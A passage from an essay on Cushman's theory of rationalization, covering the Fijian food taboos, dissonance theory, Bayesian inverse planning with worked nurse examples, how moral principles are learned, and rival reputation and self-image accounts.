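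The philosopher Adina Roskies finds a tension in the idea of a fiction that people go on to adopt. Once someone has adopted a constructed belief, it can cause her later actions, and she will be telling the truth when she cites it to explain them. If people rationalize as often as Cushman suggests, many of their explanations should eventually be accurate. For example, Anna's remark about their mother's trust is false as an account of why she refused this time. But if she adopts it, and next month turns down a similar request because she is thinking of their mother, the same remark will be true. It seems better to accept this than to treat it as a contradiction, but it means that "fiction" describes an explanation on a particular occasion, and that nobody can tell from the words alone whether a reason is false or was once false and has since become true.

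### What the mothers in Fiji knew

Cushman's main example of a norm is a set of food taboos for pregnant and breastfeeding women in part of Fiji. In *The evolution of cultural adaptations*, Henrich and Henrich (2010) found that the forbidden foods include the most toxic marine species. They estimate that the taboos reduce a woman's chance of fish poisoning by 30 per cent during pregnancy and 60 per cent during breastfeeding.

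A community could arrive at such taboos without anyone working out which fish are toxic. The paper's supplement, *Electronic Supplementary Information (ESM) for the Evolution of Cultural Adaptations* (2010), illustrates this with an imaginary community that has ten good foods and ten harmful ones besides its staple. People tend to copy those who seem healthy and successful, and each harmful food that someone eats makes others slightly less likely to copy her. Over the generations, the population moves towards eating the good foods and avoiding the harmful ones. A boy who wants to hunt like the best hunter he knows can't tell whether the man succeeds because of how he makes his arrows, how early he gets up, his taste for carrots or his prayers, so he does well to copy everything that isn't too burdensome. Such broad copying explains how people can benefit from a norm without knowing why it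 works, and why they also pick up so many useless practices.

In Cushman's version of the example, a mother avoids the forbidden fish simply because other women do. When she tries to make sense of this, she concludes that the fish is dangerous, and she can then work out for herself that she shouldn't feed it to her baby or to anyone who is ill. She could reach the same belief by thinking about her neighbours. If she assumes that they avoid the fish because they know it is dangerous, and trusts them, she will believe it too. Her belief will be true even if they have no such belief and are just following the norm, as she is. Cushman thinks this may be why people so readily see planning behind other people's habits. The taboo also covers some harmless relatives of the toxic species, so she will wrongly believe that those are dangerous and miss a few good meals.

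Dahl and Waltzer checked the interviews reported in the Fijian study's supplementary materials and found that most of the women believed that the foods endangered their babies. Many had further reasons to avoid them, such as other people's disapproval. Cushman had written that most mothers avoid these foods simply because of the norm, and his reply to the commentaries doesn't address this point. His example therefore doesn't fit these women, because a mother who already believes that a fish could harm her baby doesn't need to infer this from her own behaviour.

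Cushman could say that the mothers, or their grandmothers, got the belief by rationalizing the taboo. The interviews don't rule this out, because they recorded what women believed after learning to avoid the fish. But it is at least as likely that whoever taught them the taboo also told them the reason. *Local and Traditional Ecological Knowledge of Fish Poisoning in Fiji* records detailed beliefs about toxic fish among people with local knowledge of fishing grounds. They say, for example, that one species of moray eel is toxic when an edible sea worm is in season, and that another may be toxic all year, with the poison at a black spot on its backbone. These informants were not the mothers in the earlier study, but people who are told such things don't have to infer them from what they avoid. To support Cushman's version, researchers would need to find people who followed a taboo before hearing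 any reason for it, and see whether they came to believe that the food was harmful.

The Fijian taboos are also an unusually favourable case. *Food Taboos and Cultural Beliefs Influence Food Choice and Dietary Preferences*, a study of pregnant women in the Eastern Cape of South Africa, describes taboos on foods including fish, potatoes and peaches. Women there linked these foods to ringworm and weak immune systems in children, though no research has established such a connection. Some believed that they had themselves suffered for breaking a taboo. A woman who infers from the taboo that peaches are dangerous has probably acquired a false belief and given up a good food, and she may take the next case of ringworm as proof that the belief is true.

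Cushman's proposal requires norms to be useful only on average, and he has a good argument that they are. He asks us to imagine a child who never copied anyone and had to work out for herself whether bread needs yeast, kneading or an oven. Most of us would prefer bread made by an apprentice who followed instructions. This is a strong reason to follow recipes but a weaker reason to believe whatever would explain them. The apprentice's bread will rise even if he thinks that kneading drives out evil spirits. Rationalization helps him only if the norm is useful and he correctly guesses why.

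A norm may even survive for generations without working at all. Hong (2025), in *When Rituals Fail*, asks why people keep performing ceremonies to bring rain or cure illness when these so often fail in plain view. He argues that people blame each failure on something else, such as a broken taboo or an insincere participant, and that failures go unreported and fade from memory. He distinguishes explaining away failures from rationalization in Cushman's sense, but the two could easily reinforce each other. If someone infers from a rain ceremony that it must bring rain, her community's excuses for failed ceremonies would then protect that false belief.

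### A purpose for a familiar process

Long before Cushman, psychologists had explained rationalization mainly with two theories. According to Leon Festinger's theory of *cognitive dissonance*, people find it unpleasant when their actions conflict with their beliefs and desires. Since they can't undo an action, they relieve the discomfort by changing a belief or a desire. Daryl Bem's theory of *self-perception* doesn't involve discomfort. Bem held that people infer their attitudes from their own actions, much as an onlooker would. On his view, this changes a person's opinion of what her underlying beliefs and desires are, but not the beliefs and desires themselves.

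Festinger's dissonance theory suggests that Anna felt uncomfortable about refusing her brother for no good reason, and that thinking about their mother's trust relieved the discomfort. On Bem's theory, she noticed herself refusing and concluded that she must care about their mother's trust. Cushman takes from Bem the idea that she draws an inference from her action, and from Festinger the idea that she really changes her mind. He thinks that Anna may come to care about their mother's trust as a reason not to lie, although it wasn't her reason before, and that such changes are usually good for people.

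Cushman objects that both theories describe how rationalization works without explaining why people evolved to do it. Saying that people rationalize to reduce dissonance is like saying that they eat because they are hungry, which is true but doesn't explain that hunger evolved because animals need food to live. Dissonance could therefore be the feeling that drives rationalization, while Cushman's account explains what rationalization is for. Hong mentions recent replication attempts that cast doubt on whether cognitive dissonance exists. Cushman's argument about purpose could still hold if it doesn't, but the doubts could be a bigger problem for his claim that people adopt the rationalizations they construct, because he uses dissonance experiments as evidence for it.

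Eddie Harmon-Jones and Cindy Harmon-Jones, psychologists who study dissonance, reply that their version of the theory does give dissonance a purpose. Conflicting thoughts pull a person towards different actions, and reconciling the thoughts lets her act without hesitating. This would help her even if the resulting beliefs were false, whereas Cushman's account requires them to be true more often than not.

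In his response, Cushman suggests that a mind resolving a conflict should keep the more reliable side. He imagines a company with headquarters in both New York and Los Angeles that wants only one. It could compromise by moving both to Topeka, but it would do better to find out which office performs better and move the other one there. His original article was about actions that people had already performed. In the revised theory, people can also construct reasons before they act, and their reasoning can correct a habit as well as be corrected by it. Suppose habit draws a man to cake for dessert, but he has good reasons to have only tea. He may find a reason for cake, such as that it is Lisa's birthday and she would be disappointed, or he may keep his reasons and let them retrain the habit. Cushman thinks the more trustworthy source should prevail, but how people judge which one that is remains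 unclear. He hopes that research on how the brain chooses between habit and planning will help to explain it.

The revised theory is more plausible than the original but harder to refute. Whether a man changes his reasons to fit his habit or his habit to fit his reasons, the theory can explain it by assuming that he trusted the one he kept more. Until someone can predict which one a person will trust more, the theory is compatible with either result.

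### Other ways of moving information

Cushman presents rationalization as one example of *representational exchange*, his name for moving information between mental systems that store it in different forms. He thinks such exchanges are useful because a person who can convert stored values into beliefs and desires, or the reverse, can act quickly or flexibly as needed.

Forming a habit moves information in the opposite direction from rationalization. Someone who has planned the same action many times eventually does it without planning. She may store a value, such as a sense that this is a good move, or the action itself, such as the sequence of movements for tying a shoe. With a stored value, she doesn't have to predict outcomes, and with a stored action, she doesn't have to compare values either, but each shortcut makes her less able to adjust.

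People can also train their habits without acting, through what Cushman calls offline planning. He describes an Olympic skier who may walk the course a few times before the race. Back in her hotel room, she repeatedly imagines skiing down it and works out what to do at each point. When she races at close to 80 miles an hour, she has no time to plan and relies on the habits she has trained.

Similar exchanges take place when people learn from one another. Psychologists distinguish *imitation*, copying what someone does, from *emulation*, working out her goal and finding one's own way to reach it. *Representational exchange in human social learning*, a 2022 chapter by Wu, Vélez and Cushman, draws finer distinctions. A learner can copy an action without knowing why it works, infer how valuable the action is, or infer the other person's beliefs about the world and what she finds rewarding. The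 deeper inferences take more effort, but they give the learner knowledge that is more flexible and easier to combine with other things she knows. The chapter attributes the power of human social learning to our ability to choose among these strategies and to convert the results of one into another.

Suppose a boy watches his aunt soak beans overnight before she cooks them. If he copies her exactly, he will cook good beans but won't know what to do when he has only an hour. If he works out that soaking softens them, he can look for a faster way to do that. He can also copy her now and work out the reason years later. Vélez, Wu and Cushman (2022), in *Representational exchange in social learning*, propose that people gain causal insight from cultural practices in this way, by imitating first and understanding later. They also argue that the trade-off between effort and flexibility helps to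 explain why people copy even practical actions so closely instead of going straight for the goal. This setting suits Cushman's idea better than the Fijian taboos do, because it requires only that the learner doesn't yet know the reason, not that nobody does.

Thought experiments are another of Cushman's examples. Years of watching things fall have taught us to anticipate how objects move. A physicist can imagine a case, notice what she expects to happen, and work out a general law that would explain it. The law is slower than her intuitions for predicting where an apple will land, but unlike them, it can help land someone on the moon. People may learn about their desires in a similar way. In one study Cushman discusses, researchers asked people whether they would leave Earth forever to travel the universe with friendly aliens. Most were highly confident of their answers, and some said they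 had learned something from the question, for instance that they valued their relationships more than they had thought.

These comparisons make rationalization look less peculiar. If the mind regularly turns plans into habits, it would not be very surprising if it could also turn habits into material for plans. But athletes' mental rehearsal is not evidence that Anna learns from her refusal, and Cushman says he isn't offering a formal model that would connect the two. The comparison with thought experiments is closer, since both start from a reaction that a person can't fully explain. Still, a physicist can check her law by dropping an apple, and it is much less clear how Anna could check a moral principle she had worked out from her reaction to a lie.

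### Feelings that may already weigh the odds

The philosopher Peter Railton likes Cushman's account and wants to extend it to emotions. He points out that much everyday rationalization concerns feelings. A woman who feels uneasy around a new acquaintance may wonder whether the problem is him, herself or the situation, whether she is overreacting, and whether she is prejudiced. Railton thinks that such a feeling combines many pieces of information about how to act and what other people might do, and that she has to separate them to make good use of the feeling.

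This leads Railton to question whether "non-rational" is the right word for the systems that rationalization learns from. Cushman uses "rational" both for deliberate reasoning and for any process that uses evidence to estimate how likely and how rewarding outcomes are, and chooses accordingly. Railton cites research suggesting that our emotions do the latter without deliberate reasoning. He adds that habits may draw on the same estimates, and that following norms probably does too. If so, rationalization lets deliberate reasoning share information with processes that were already weighing outcomes in their own way, rather than connecting a rational system to non-rational ones.

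In his response, Cushman accepts that people rationalize emotions as well as actions, and that they can learn what to think from a feeling even if they never act on it. He still calls emotion and habit non-rational without arguing for the label, but his main argument doesn't depend on it. Information can be worth converting whenever one system holds it in a form that another can't use, whether or not we call the first system rational. Railton's suggestion would strengthen the argument, because a feeling that already takes account of likely outcomes is better evidence about them than a reflex is.

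If Anna refused because of unease that was sensitive to the chance of discovery, and not because of a fixed stored value, then her reason was at least partly true, even though she put it into words only when her brother asked. That would weaken the claim that her explanation is a fiction. Her reaction to the news that their mother was moving abroad would help distinguish the two possibilities, because unease that tracked the risk should fade.

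## How a learned aversion could become a moral principle

Cushman's article discusses morality only briefly, in a passage on *reflective equilibrium*, the practice of adjusting one's judgments about cases and one's general principles until they agree. He calls it a canonical case of representational exchange but doesn't work through a moral example. However, we can apply the inference he describes for snakes and fish to an aversion to lying.

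### Planning in reverse

The inference uses Bayes' rule:

P(d, b | a) ∝ P(a | d, b) × P(d, b)

Here a is an observed action, and d and b are desires and beliefs that might explain it. P(d, b), the *prior*, is how probable that combination seemed before the action. P(a | d, b), the *likelihood*, is how probable the action would be if the person had those desires and beliefs and planned accordingly. P(d, b | a), the *posterior*, is how probable the combination is now that the action has happened. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". To get probabilities, we multiply prior by likelihood for each explanation and divide each product by the sum of all the products.

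Inverse planning runs ordinary planning once for each candidate set of beliefs and desires, to see how strongly that set would have favoured what the person did. Sets that made the action likely become more probable, and the others become less so. In rationalization, the person applies this method to her own actions. Cushman points out that computer scientists use the same method, which they call inverse reinforcement learning, to make machines work out people's goals by watching them.

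Suppose a patient asks a nurse one evening whether his scan was clear. It wasn't, and the doctor won't come until morning. She could say yes and let him sleep, but she finds herself refusing, and on the way home she wonders why. She considers three explanations. The figures for them are invented for this example.

| Explanation | Prior | Likelihood of refusing | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
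| Lies harm patients later | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.240 | 0.53 |
| Lying is wrong whatever follows | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.095 | 0.21 |
| Nothing is at stake | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.120 | 0.26 |

"Lies harm patients later" is shorthand for a belief about lies combined with a desire to spare patients harm, and "lying is wrong whatever follows" is shorthand for a desire not to lie for its own sake. At first she thought it most likely that nothing was at stake, but someone who thought so would have told the lie four times out of five. Since she didn't tell it, she now considers the explanation about harm the most likely.

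A week later, a man with a few hours to live asks her whether his brother has phoned. Nobody has phoned, and the man will die before he can find out, so a lie would do no later harm. She again refuses to lie. If harm were her only objection to lying, she would have no more reason to refuse than someone who thought nothing was at stake, so the likelihood for that explanation falls to 0.20.

| Explanation | Probability before | Likelihood of refusing | Probability after |
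|---|---|---|---|
| Lies harm patients later | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Lying is wrong whatever follows | 0.21 | 0.95 | 0.56 |
| Nothing is at stake | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

(The last column adds up to 1.01 because of rounding.) After two refusals, the nurse has something like a moral principle, though nobody taught it to her.

### What the principle adds, and what is false about it

If the nurse adopts the principle, she can apply it to cases she has never met. A colleague on a children's ward might ask her whether it is all right to tell a child that an injection won't hurt. She has never worked with children and may have no reaction to go by. But if lying is wrong regardless of the consequences, the answer is no. If lies are wrong because of the harm they do later, the answer depends on whether the child will trust the next nurse less. She can also plan ahead, for instance by asking doctors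 to give out results before the evening so that patients don't have to ask her. A stored value could lead her to take such precautions only after she had been through the whole sequence of events, probably several times.

If both refusals came from a single stored value that she acquired from occasions when lying went badly, then her explanation is a fiction, because neither a belief about patients nor a principle contributed to them. Cushman expects such fictions to be useful on the whole. The woman's conclusion about the man with the scan may well be useful, since lies to patients are often discovered and cause harm.

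Her conclusion from the dying man's case is more doubtful. Like Anna's, her stored value doesn't adjust to circumstances, so she would have refused to lie to him whether or not it was wrong. Her refusal therefore gave her no new evidence about lying, yet it raised the probability of the absolute principle from 0.21 to 0.56. More generally, learned aversions often persist in situations where the act no longer does any damage, and anyone who assumes that such behaviour was planned will tend to conclude that the act is bad in itself. Some people may have come to believe in absolute moral rules this way. If so, the rules are absolute because the aversions behind them don't adjust to circumstances, not because of anything those people learned from experience.

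The nurse could have avoided the mistake by adding a fourth explanation, that her upbringing left her with a dislike of lying. This explanation predicts both refusals just as well as the absolute principle does, so further refusals won't change the odds between the two. In a commentary on Cushman's article, Stephen Weinberg and Jonathan Weinberg argue more generally that people consider only a restricted set of explanations for what they do, because they are biased towards seeing behaviour as rational, and that rationalization won't help them when the true explanation is outside that set.

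### What a habit could teach its owner

It is fairly easy to see how someone could learn from her instincts or norms, which draw on the experience of her ancestors or neighbours. Habits are harder to account for, as Cushman acknowledges, because they draw on the same experiences and rewards as a person's plans. The experience that taught her to flip the switch when she enters a room should also have taught her that the switch turns on the light. A man who habitually eats cake could infer that he likes it, but he should already know that from eating it. The puzzle matters for morality because an aversion to lying learned from childhood rewards and punishments counts as a habit in this sense.

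A habit can outlast the belief that would have explained it. People often remember that they liked a restaurant, or that a colleague made them uneasy, after forgetting everything that happened. Habits and beliefs also depend on separate learning processes, so people may pick up a habit without ever forming the belief, perhaps because they weren't paying attention. Both explanations fit moral aversions. Someone who learned to dislike lying at the age of five has probably forgotten most of the occasions that taught her to, and may not have understood at the time why the adults were upset. Her aversion doesn't record why lying went badly, so she will reconstruct whichever history now seems most plausible to her.

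Cushman's answer for desires begins with the fact that people value many actions only as steps towards something else. A farmer ploughs in spring to eat in autumn. The value of such a step is hard to estimate, and habit and planning estimate it in different ways. In chess, habit learning works backwards from a checkmate and strengthens the moves that led to it, whereas planning works forwards by imagining sequences of moves and judging where they lead. A player who has won many games after an early bishop move may feel drawn to it without being able to calculate far enough ahead to see why it is good. This seems to me the better answer, because it would apply even to someone who had forgotten nothing.

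Habits can also suggest *subgoals*, the intermediate steps people aim for in a task. Someone who wants coffee plans to grind the beans, find a filter and heat the water. Theories of planning still don't explain well how people discover useful subgoals. Cushman describes a tennis player who habitually rushes to the net after serving so that she can volley the return. She explains this by saying that she wanted to use her advantage while her opponent was on the defensive. She already wanted to win the point, and her habit already gave rushing forward a high value, but her explanation gives her a new aim, to serve and volley, which she can use in planning. She might, for example, practise serves that give her more time to reach the net. Similarly, the nurse might come to see her refusals as protecting her patients' trust, and start telling new patients that she will always answer them honestly.

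The philosophers Samantha Berthelette and Christopher Kalbach accept what Cushman says about instincts and norms but doubt that anyone learns from habits in this way. They argue that when a habit works, a standing belief and desire already explain it. The person wants light and believes that the switch will provide it, so she doesn't need to construct a belief or desire. When the habit misfires and she lights up a sleeping baby's room, she admits her mistake and says she forgot about the baby. They don't think the cake eater supports Cushman's view of habits either. If he sees no reason to stop eating cake, it isn't clear what he would rationalize. If he sees good reasons to stop but carries on, he is showing weakness of will, which philosophers generally consider intentional.

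Cushman replies that his critics seem to assume that every habit starts as a reasoned action and becomes automatic through repetition, as in practising a piano piece. Some habits do start this way, but people also learn the value of actions directly from reward, and these values may never have depended on beliefs about what causes what. This answers half of the critics' objection if people do learn this way, which is disputed. But it doesn't give them the habit they were looking for, one from which someone has learned something.

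A childhood aversion to lying might be a better example than light switches or cake, because a five-year-old has few existing beliefs about trust. But the other half of the objection has some force against the nurse. She refused the dying man when a lie could do no harm, much as someone might turn on the light in the baby's room. Berthelette and Kalbach would probably expect her to say that she just doesn't like lying, and to conclude nothing further.

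### When to discount a reaction

The nurse therefore needs a way to tell whether the aversion is a mistake or reflects something worth learning. People make this kind of judgment when they jump away from a snake and then realize it is rubber. Cushman doesn't formalize this step, and a simple attempt to do so shows why it is difficult.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a woman thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that rubber snakes are dangerous. She would jump away from one 95 per cent of the time if they were dangerous, but only 2 per cent of the time if they were harmless and she planned everything she did. By Bayes' rule, her jump should raise her estimate of the danger from 1 per cent to 32 per cent, which is absurd. Now suppose she realizes that instinct makes people jump away from anything shaped like a snake, so she would jump 90 per cent of the time even if rubber snakes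 were harmless. Her estimate then stays at about 1 per cent.

But the same correction would stop her from learning anything from a real snake, because instinct would make her jump away from that too, whether or not it was dangerous. To learn from the real snake, she has to ask why people have the instinct. They are more likely to have it if snakes harmed their ancestors, so the instinct is evidence that snakes are dangerous. It is not evidence about rubber snakes, because the danger from real ones is enough to explain it. She is now asking what produced her reaction and doesn't have to pretend that she acted on a belief. This reasoning is closer to a true inverse of the function by which, in Cushman's notation, natural selection turns facts about the world into a policy.

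If the nurse reasons in this way, she can infer from her aversion that lying has often gone badly for her or for people around her. That gives her a reason to be honest with the man who asked about his scan, because lying to him carries the usual dangers, but much less reason to be honest with the dying man. There may be excellent reasons for telling dying people the truth, but she can't infer them from her refusal. The fiction and the more accurate inference lead to the same conclusions as long as circumstances resemble those in which she acquired the aversion, but they lead to different ones when circumstances change, which is when she most needs a principle.

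It is unclear whether people discount their own habits correctly. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* reports that people interpreting someone else's behaviour are sensitive to factors that make habit or planning more likely. Cushman cites the same research as evidence that people see reasoning behind others' actions far more often than it is there. If people treat their own behaviour similarly, the nurse is more likely to read too much into her refusals than too little.

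### Principles drawn from verdicts

The evidence that people build moral principles out of their verdicts is better, and much of it comes from Cushman's earlier work. In *The Philosopher in the Theater*, Cushman and Greene (2011) propose that people construct general principles from their intuitive responses to particular cases. They note that people often judge in line with a principle they aren't aware of, and that some of these patterns appear in early childhood. The process seems to continue in experts, since whether philosophers accept a principle can depend on the order in which they have just judged two cases.

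But people don't turn every pattern in their verdicts into a principle. For example, they judge it worse to push someone in front of a train than to flip a switch that drops him there. When they notice that physical force made the difference, they often reject it as morally irrelevant. One participant wrote that the view was "hard to justify now". As with the rubber snake, people recognize what moved them and decline to learn from it.

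Cushman and Young (2011), in *Patterns of Moral Judgment Derive From Nonmoral Psychological Representations*, compared moral stories with similar nonmoral ones to find out where such patterns come from. In one moral story, Ed is rushing five sick people to hospital when a cord hanging from his car knocks a climber off a cliff. Jack, in the same hurry, drives past a falling climber who could have saved himself by grabbing the cord if Jack had slowed down. In the nonmoral versions, the men are late for the theatre and a rock takes the climber's place. Twenty people judged the moral stories and twenty others judged the nonmoral ones.

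The people who read about rocks and similar objects saw no moral difference between acting and failing to act. Yet they thought the agent played a larger part in causing the outcome by acting (an average rating of 1.80) than by failing to act (3.79), on a scale from 1 (a very large part) to 7 (no part). They also rated outcomes brought about as a means to a goal as more intended than side effects (2.88 against 4.03, with 1 again the strongest rating). So people see more causation in actions, and more intention in means, even when nothing moral is at stake. If they then apply a simple rule against causing harm intentionally, their moral judgments will show both differences.

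In another experiment, 500 people online rated wrongness from 1 to 7 in stories about harm with intention or causation removed. When the harm was an accident, they no longer judged harm as a means to be worse than harm as a side effect (2.37 against 2.76). When an attempt to harm someone failed, they no longer judged actions to be worse than omissions (4.86 against 5.15). Cushman and Young predicted both results, but the gap between actions and omissions was only 0.17 points even in ordinary cases, so there was little difference to remove.

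In an earlier study, a large majority of people who had to justify verdicts like these cited the difference between acting and failing to act. One wrote, "All things being equal, inaction is more just than action." These people correctly identify what their verdicts depended on, but Cushman and Young think that they also turn a feature of how they perceive causes into a specifically moral rule.

A brain-imaging study that Cushman and Greene describe suggests that people make the moral judgment first and form the rule afterward. A brain region used in applying explicit rules was more active when participants judged harmful omissions than when they judged harmful actions. It was most active in the participants who condemned the omissions, whereas if participants had been applying a rule that excuses omissions, it should have been most active in those who excused them most. It apparently takes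 effort to judge a harmful omission as harshly as a harmful action, but not to judge it more leniently.

This research supports Cushman's view that people construct principles from reactions that didn't depend on those principles, but it gives less reason to trust the principles themselves. If Cushman and Young are right, the distinction between killing and letting die reflects how people perceive causes, and doesn't necessarily reflect anything they have learned about which has worse outcomes. People may also end up with principles that conflict. In *The psychology of dilemmas and the philosophy of morality*, Cushman and Young (2009) argue that separate psychological mechanisms give conflicting answers to moral dilemmas, and that key claims of rival moral theories ultimately derive from these mechanisms.

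Cushman and Greene also explain why such principles are hard to correct. Unlike a physicist with a law of motion, someone with a moral principle can test it only against her own moral reactions. The nurse would be testing hers against the aversion that produced it. Cushman is more hopeful in his 2020 article because he thinks such reactions carry information about what is good for people, at least in terms of fitness. Both views could be right about different principles, and a person with only her own reactions to go on would have trouble telling which kind of principle she had.

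The philosopher Shaun Nichols offers another account in *Rational Rules*, arguing that people use general-purpose statistical reasoning to learn moral rules from cases. *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, by Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, applies the *size principle*, which also plays a part in how people learn words. Under this principle, when two hypotheses fit the evidence and one covers only part of what the other covers, the narrower one is more probable.

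Suppose a child hears adults condemn four actions, each of which caused harm. The rule behind these judgments might forbid only causing harm, or it might also forbid allowing it. If the wider rule covers twice as many kinds of conduct and the child hears a random sample of violations, the chance that all four would be cases of causing harm is 1 in 16 under the wider rule and 100% under the narrower one. A child who initially thought the two rules equally likely should now favour the narrower one by 16 to 1. She would have learned to distinguish causing harm from allowing it without any special emotion or innate moral grammar. Nichols and colleagues offer their account as an alternative to those two explanations.

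The child in Nichols's account and the nurse both reason in a broadly Bayesian way, but the child learns from what other people condemn, while the nurse learns from what she herself refuses to do. According to a review by María Soledad Paladino, Nichols holds that moral judgments rest on structured rules and that aversion alone can't explain them, though people may not be conscious of the reasoning by which they learned the rules. If the nurse instead learned a rule against lying this way as a child, the rule itself made her refuse, and she explains her refusal accurately when she finally puts the rule into words.

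Her two refusals fit either account. To tell them apart, researchers could compare people who heard the same things condemned in childhood but were rewarded and punished differently. If their moral rules are the same, they probably learned them from those examples. If the rules differ along with the rewards and punishments, Cushman's account becomes more plausible.

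## Rival accounts: reputation, cooperation and self-image

Anna looked for a reason only when her brother asked her for one. On Cushman's account, the question was just a prompt, and the reason is valuable because of what Anna can do with it later. Several commentators on his article agree that people wouldn't put so much effort into inventing reasons without some benefit, but they think the main benefit is how the reasons affect other people, such as her brother, or how they make the speaker feel about herself. Most of these benefits don't depend on the reasons being true, so if one of them is the main benefit, Anna should be warier of the reasons she comes up with.

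### Reasons for an audience

Altay and Mercier (2020), in *Rationalizations primarily serve reputation management, not decision making*, reject the suggestion that their account and Cushman's simply complement each other, because the two make different predictions. If people construct reasons to plan better, an audience shouldn't matter much, and the resulting beliefs should usually be accurate. If people construct reasons to protect their reputations, an audience should affect both whether they do so and which reasons they give. They should also accept some false beliefs because other people approve of those beliefs.

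Altay and Mercier cite dissonance experiments in which people were less likely to feel uncomfortable about an action, or to rationalize it, when it was private. The first of these, Tice (1992), was about how presenting themselves to others changes people's view of themselves. An audience may well matter more for that than for a belief about which fish are poisonous. Reputation also can't easily explain why people rationalize private actions at all, unless they are preparing for questions they expect later.

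An audience can also influence which reasons people find. In a study by Briley and colleagues, asking people to justify their decisions made participants in Hong Kong more likely to choose a compromise option and participants in the United States less likely to. Both groups moved towards the choice that people in their own culture would accept more easily. This is good evidence that people anticipate what listeners will think, but weaker evidence that they chose badly, since a compromise isn't inherently worse.

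Altay and Mercier also point out that dissonance experiments change explicit beliefs, which people can state, but not implicit attitudes, which show up in automatic reactions. They argue that better planning would require changes in both, whereas only a belief that people can state affects their reputation. But Cushman should expect the same result, because on his view Anna's explicit beliefs take information from her aversion to lying, and the aversion itself need not change.

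Altay and Mercier argue that a reason impresses people only if it commits the speaker, which would explain why Anna later acts on a reason she gave only to impress her brother. By mentioning their mother's trust, Anna tells her brother that she shares his values, that she refused because of them, and that she will stick to them. If she later lies to their mother for her own convenience, he will think worse of her than if she had never mentioned trust. This account could be tested by checking whether Anna keeps to her reason around people who have heard it and feels freer to drop it elsewhere. If she has really learned something about how lies come out, that lesson should guide her in any company.

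### Reasons that other people can use

The philosopher Neil Levy thinks that people construct reasons largely to share what they know. Anna can't give her brother her aversion to lying, but she can tell him that their mother would find out. He can use that information, or correct it if he knows, say, that their mother is moving abroad and won't hear about it. Levy argues that such criticism benefits both sides, and that stating beliefs explicitly lets later generations build on them. People who explain what they were trying to do also show a learner which parts of an action to copy.

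Levy's account is the closest to Cushman's, because reasons must contain some truth to be of much use to a listener. The two differ over when people should need to construct reasons. Cushman thinks they need to when a verdict came from an instinct, a habit or a norm. Philip Pärnamets, Petter Johansson and Lars Hall, who study choice blindness, object that moral and political opinions also come from explicit argument. When someone invents a defence of such an opinion, she seems to be rationalizing something her own capacity for planning produced, and it is hard to see what that capacity could learn from this. If reasons carry information between people, this problem does not arise, because the listener may lack the reason even if the speaker once had it.

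Pärnamets and his co-authors also describe participants who accept a choice that the experimenter has secretly swapped, try to explain it, and admit that they have no idea why they made it. The researchers ask whether these participants are irrational if rationalization is rational. Cushman doesn't have to conclude that they are, because the participants never made the choice. They could learn nothing from it, and admitting ignorance was the best response available.

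Some evidence shows people constructing reasons that are both true and useful to others. Wim De Neys, a psychologist who studies intuitive and deliberate thinking, describes experiments in which people answer a problem quickly, then again after thinking it over. In one problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Good reasoners often see at once that the ball costs 5 cents, but struggle to explain why until they have had time to think. De Neys suggests that the explanation helps them persuade others, since an argument that people can check is more convincing than a feeling. Cushman counts these results in favour of his own view, and they do show that people can find sound reasons for a correct intuition. However, Anna cannot check her intuition about lying in the way that anyone can check the price of the ball with arithmetic.

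Stanford, Thomas and Sarnecka (2020), in *Rationalization may improve predictability rather than accuracy*, propose that rationalization has a social benefit that doesn't require true beliefs. People want partners whose behaviour they can predict, and someone whose beliefs, desires and actions fit together is easier to predict. Rebecca Saxe and Daniel Nettle similarly suggest that a person torn between several fears and desires behaves confusingly to others, and that a single tidy explanation makes her easier to work with.

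If predictability is the goal, rationalization should sometimes make beliefs less accurate so that they fit together better. Stanford and colleagues offer two findings in support, along with a theoretical worry that repeated rationalization would count the same impulse over and over. Liu and Ditto found that when an argument changed people's minds about whether the death penalty is morally defensible, they also changed their minds about how well it deters crime. In an earlier study by Stanford and colleagues, people thought a child left alone was in more danger if the parent had gone to meet a lover than if the parent had gone to work, although the child's circumstances were identical.

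Both findings are a problem for Cushman's account, because people drew factual conclusions from a moral reaction, and those conclusions had little to do with the facts. But neither finding shows that anyone became easier to predict, so they support the objection to Cushman better than they support the alternative.

A *predictive explanation* lets a listener foresee someone's verdicts on new cases, whether or not it is faithful. Anna's reason may not do this. Her brother has heard that she refused because their mother would find out, so he will expect her to help with a lie that nobody could discover. If her stored aversion still controls what she does, she will refuse that too. He could have predicted her better if she had said that she doesn't like lying. Her constructed reason makes her more predictable only if she starts to live by it, so this account depends on adoption as much as Cushman's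 does.

### Self-image and decisiveness

People also make excuses that nobody else will hear. The philosopher Jake Quilty-Dunn thinks these excuses protect three beliefs most people hold about themselves: that they are good, competent and stable. When something they have done threatens one of these beliefs, they feel bad and change some other belief to remove the threat. He regards this as part of a "psychological immune system" that keeps people motivated, since someone who saw her failings accurately might become depressed and give up.

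On this account, people should rationalize most when an action makes them think badly of themselves, which is not necessarily when they could learn most from it. They should also rationalize less if they already think badly of themselves. Quilty-Dunn cites an experiment by Glass in which people who chose to give someone electric shocks for wrong answers came to like that person less, but not if their self-esteem had just been lowered. He adds, more tentatively, that depressed people are less prone than healthy people to overestimate how much control they have.

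Quilty-Dunn's main example is meat. He reports that people who had just eaten beef jerky were less inclined to believe that cows have emotions than people who had eaten cashews. In the original study, *The role of meat consumption in the denial of moral status* (2010), participants ate dried beef or dried nuts and then answered questions about animals. Eating beef reduced the moral status they gave a cow and the concern they thought people owe animals in general, but it lowered their ratings of the cow's capacity to suffer only indirectly. Bratanova (2011) also summarizes the result as a fall in moral concern for cows. The finding therefore supports Quilty-Dunn's view that eating meat changes how people value animals more clearly than it supports his claim that it changes what they believe about animals' minds.

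Inverse planning could produce a similar change. Suppose, with invented figures, that a woman thinks it 80 per cent likely that cows suffer a great deal, and 70 per cent likely that she puts animals' suffering above a good meal. If both were true, she would eat beef only one time in ten. Otherwise she would always eat it. If she then eats beef, Bayes' rule implies that her belief that cows suffer a great deal should drop from 80 per cent to about 60, because she may have eaten it either because cows don't suffer much or because she cares less than she thought. If she is instead certain that she puts animals' suffering first, she can't explain the meal by doubting how much she cares, and her belief about cows drops to 29 per cent.

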